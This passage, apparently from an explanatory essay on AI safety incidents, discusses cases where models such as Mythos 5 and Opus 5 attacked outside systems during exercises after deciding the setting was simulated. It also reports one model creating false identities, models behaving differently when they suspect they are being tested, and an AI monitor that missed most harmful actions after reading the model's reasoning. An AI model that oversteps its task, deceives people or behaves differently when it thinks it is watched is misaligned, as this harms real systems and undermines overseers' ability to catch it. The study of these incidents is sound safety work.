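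Two kinds of suspicion seem to have opposite effects on models. A model may attack if it thinks the company is simulated and nobody will get hurt, but refrain if it thinks someone is watching to test whether it behaves. In Anthropic's own simulated exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, and only when they had written that the situation was fake. It was fake, so those runs don't show what the models would do to a real company.

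Two models can behave identically for different reasons. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's 100 exercises. But in their reasoning, Opus 5.5 mostly cited harm or the limits of the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. If those were their real reasons, GPT-5.5 is more likely to attack once the obstacles are gone.

### Aims beyond the task

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models in its four incidents had an aim beyond its assigned exercise or had tried to evade oversight. Mythos 5 briefly looked for money on the internet because it needed to pay for a registration, and it stopped looking when it found a free way to register. Someone who saw only that search in the transcript might think that getting money was the model's own aim. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its exercise impossible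 and tried eight times to give up. It attacked outside systems only after a fault in the set-up had prevented it from quitting.

This is useful evidence, but the three main incidents comprised only six runs, all on similar exercises, and an aim unrelated to hacking might never have affected them. The finding is also narrow, because a model can deceive people to complete a task without having any further reason to deceive them. In AISI's incident, the model created false identities, and *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes its conduct as severe overreach and dishonesty.

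We also don't know exactly what the models wanted from the task. It may have been the secret text, a high score or simply an acceptable way to finish. Anthropic changed the research model's instructions to let it end the exercise without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. The model then always ended the exercise within four turns of discovering that its target had gone down. Without this option, it kept looking for targets, even after correctly concluding that those it had found were real. This suggests that it didn't want the secret text above all else. Järviniemi and colleagues think the motive behind Mythos 5's biased reasoning was probably to complete assigned tasks, but they say this is difficult to analyse.

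METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents independently, and AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is separate and relied only on Anthropic's August risk report.

### A hidden belief or no definite belief

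Anthropic and AISI treated claims about what a model believed and wanted as correctable by evidence. Anthropic dropped its July explanation because it fit the evidence poorly, without having to explain how the network produced each word. Neither organisation could establish whether Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

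Mythos 5 may have had a definite belief that the investigators couldn't read. A representationalist would expect some internal state to have represented the internet as real or as simulated, and to have influenced the model's decisions as a belief would. The autoencoder seemed to pick up doubts that the model hadn't written down, and these might be signs of that state. If so, better tools might one day settle whether the model was sincere.

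Alternatively, there may have been no definite belief to find. When Anna believes that it will rain, she says so to whoever asks, takes an umbrella and cancels her picnic. What Mythos 5 said and did was not consistent in this way. It wrote that its surroundings were simulated, judged much of the same evidence to be real when it saw that evidence in isolation, admitted more in a private note, and acted in much the same way whether or not it wrote that its target might be real. This could be a case where, as Dennett accepted can happen, no deeper fact decides between two interpretations.

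Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training might have produced something like this by favouring models that draw a conclusion partly because acting on it helps to finish the task, whatever the evidence. A state formed this way would guide the model's reasoning as a belief does, but it would respond to usefulness where a belief should respond to evidence. It could still be a belief, since people also sometimes believe what is convenient. But we learn less from calling a state a belief when it responds less to evidence.

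The results so far don't settle which reading is right, because answers would vary with the question whether the model had no settled belief or had one and reported it unreliably. Intervening on the model's internal signals might help. If researchers found a signal for "this is real" that stayed the same however they asked the question, and strengthening it made the model stop, that would be good evidence that Mythos 5 had a belief it wasn't reporting. If they searched thoroughly and found only signals that changed with the wording, the model more plausibly had no single belief.

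Developers can take some precautions before they know what a model believed or wanted. Anthropic tested whether an AI monitor it uses to look for sabotage and reckless behaviour would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. When the monitor could read the model's reasoning, it accepted that everything was simulated and flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When it could see only the actions and their results, it flagged about half.
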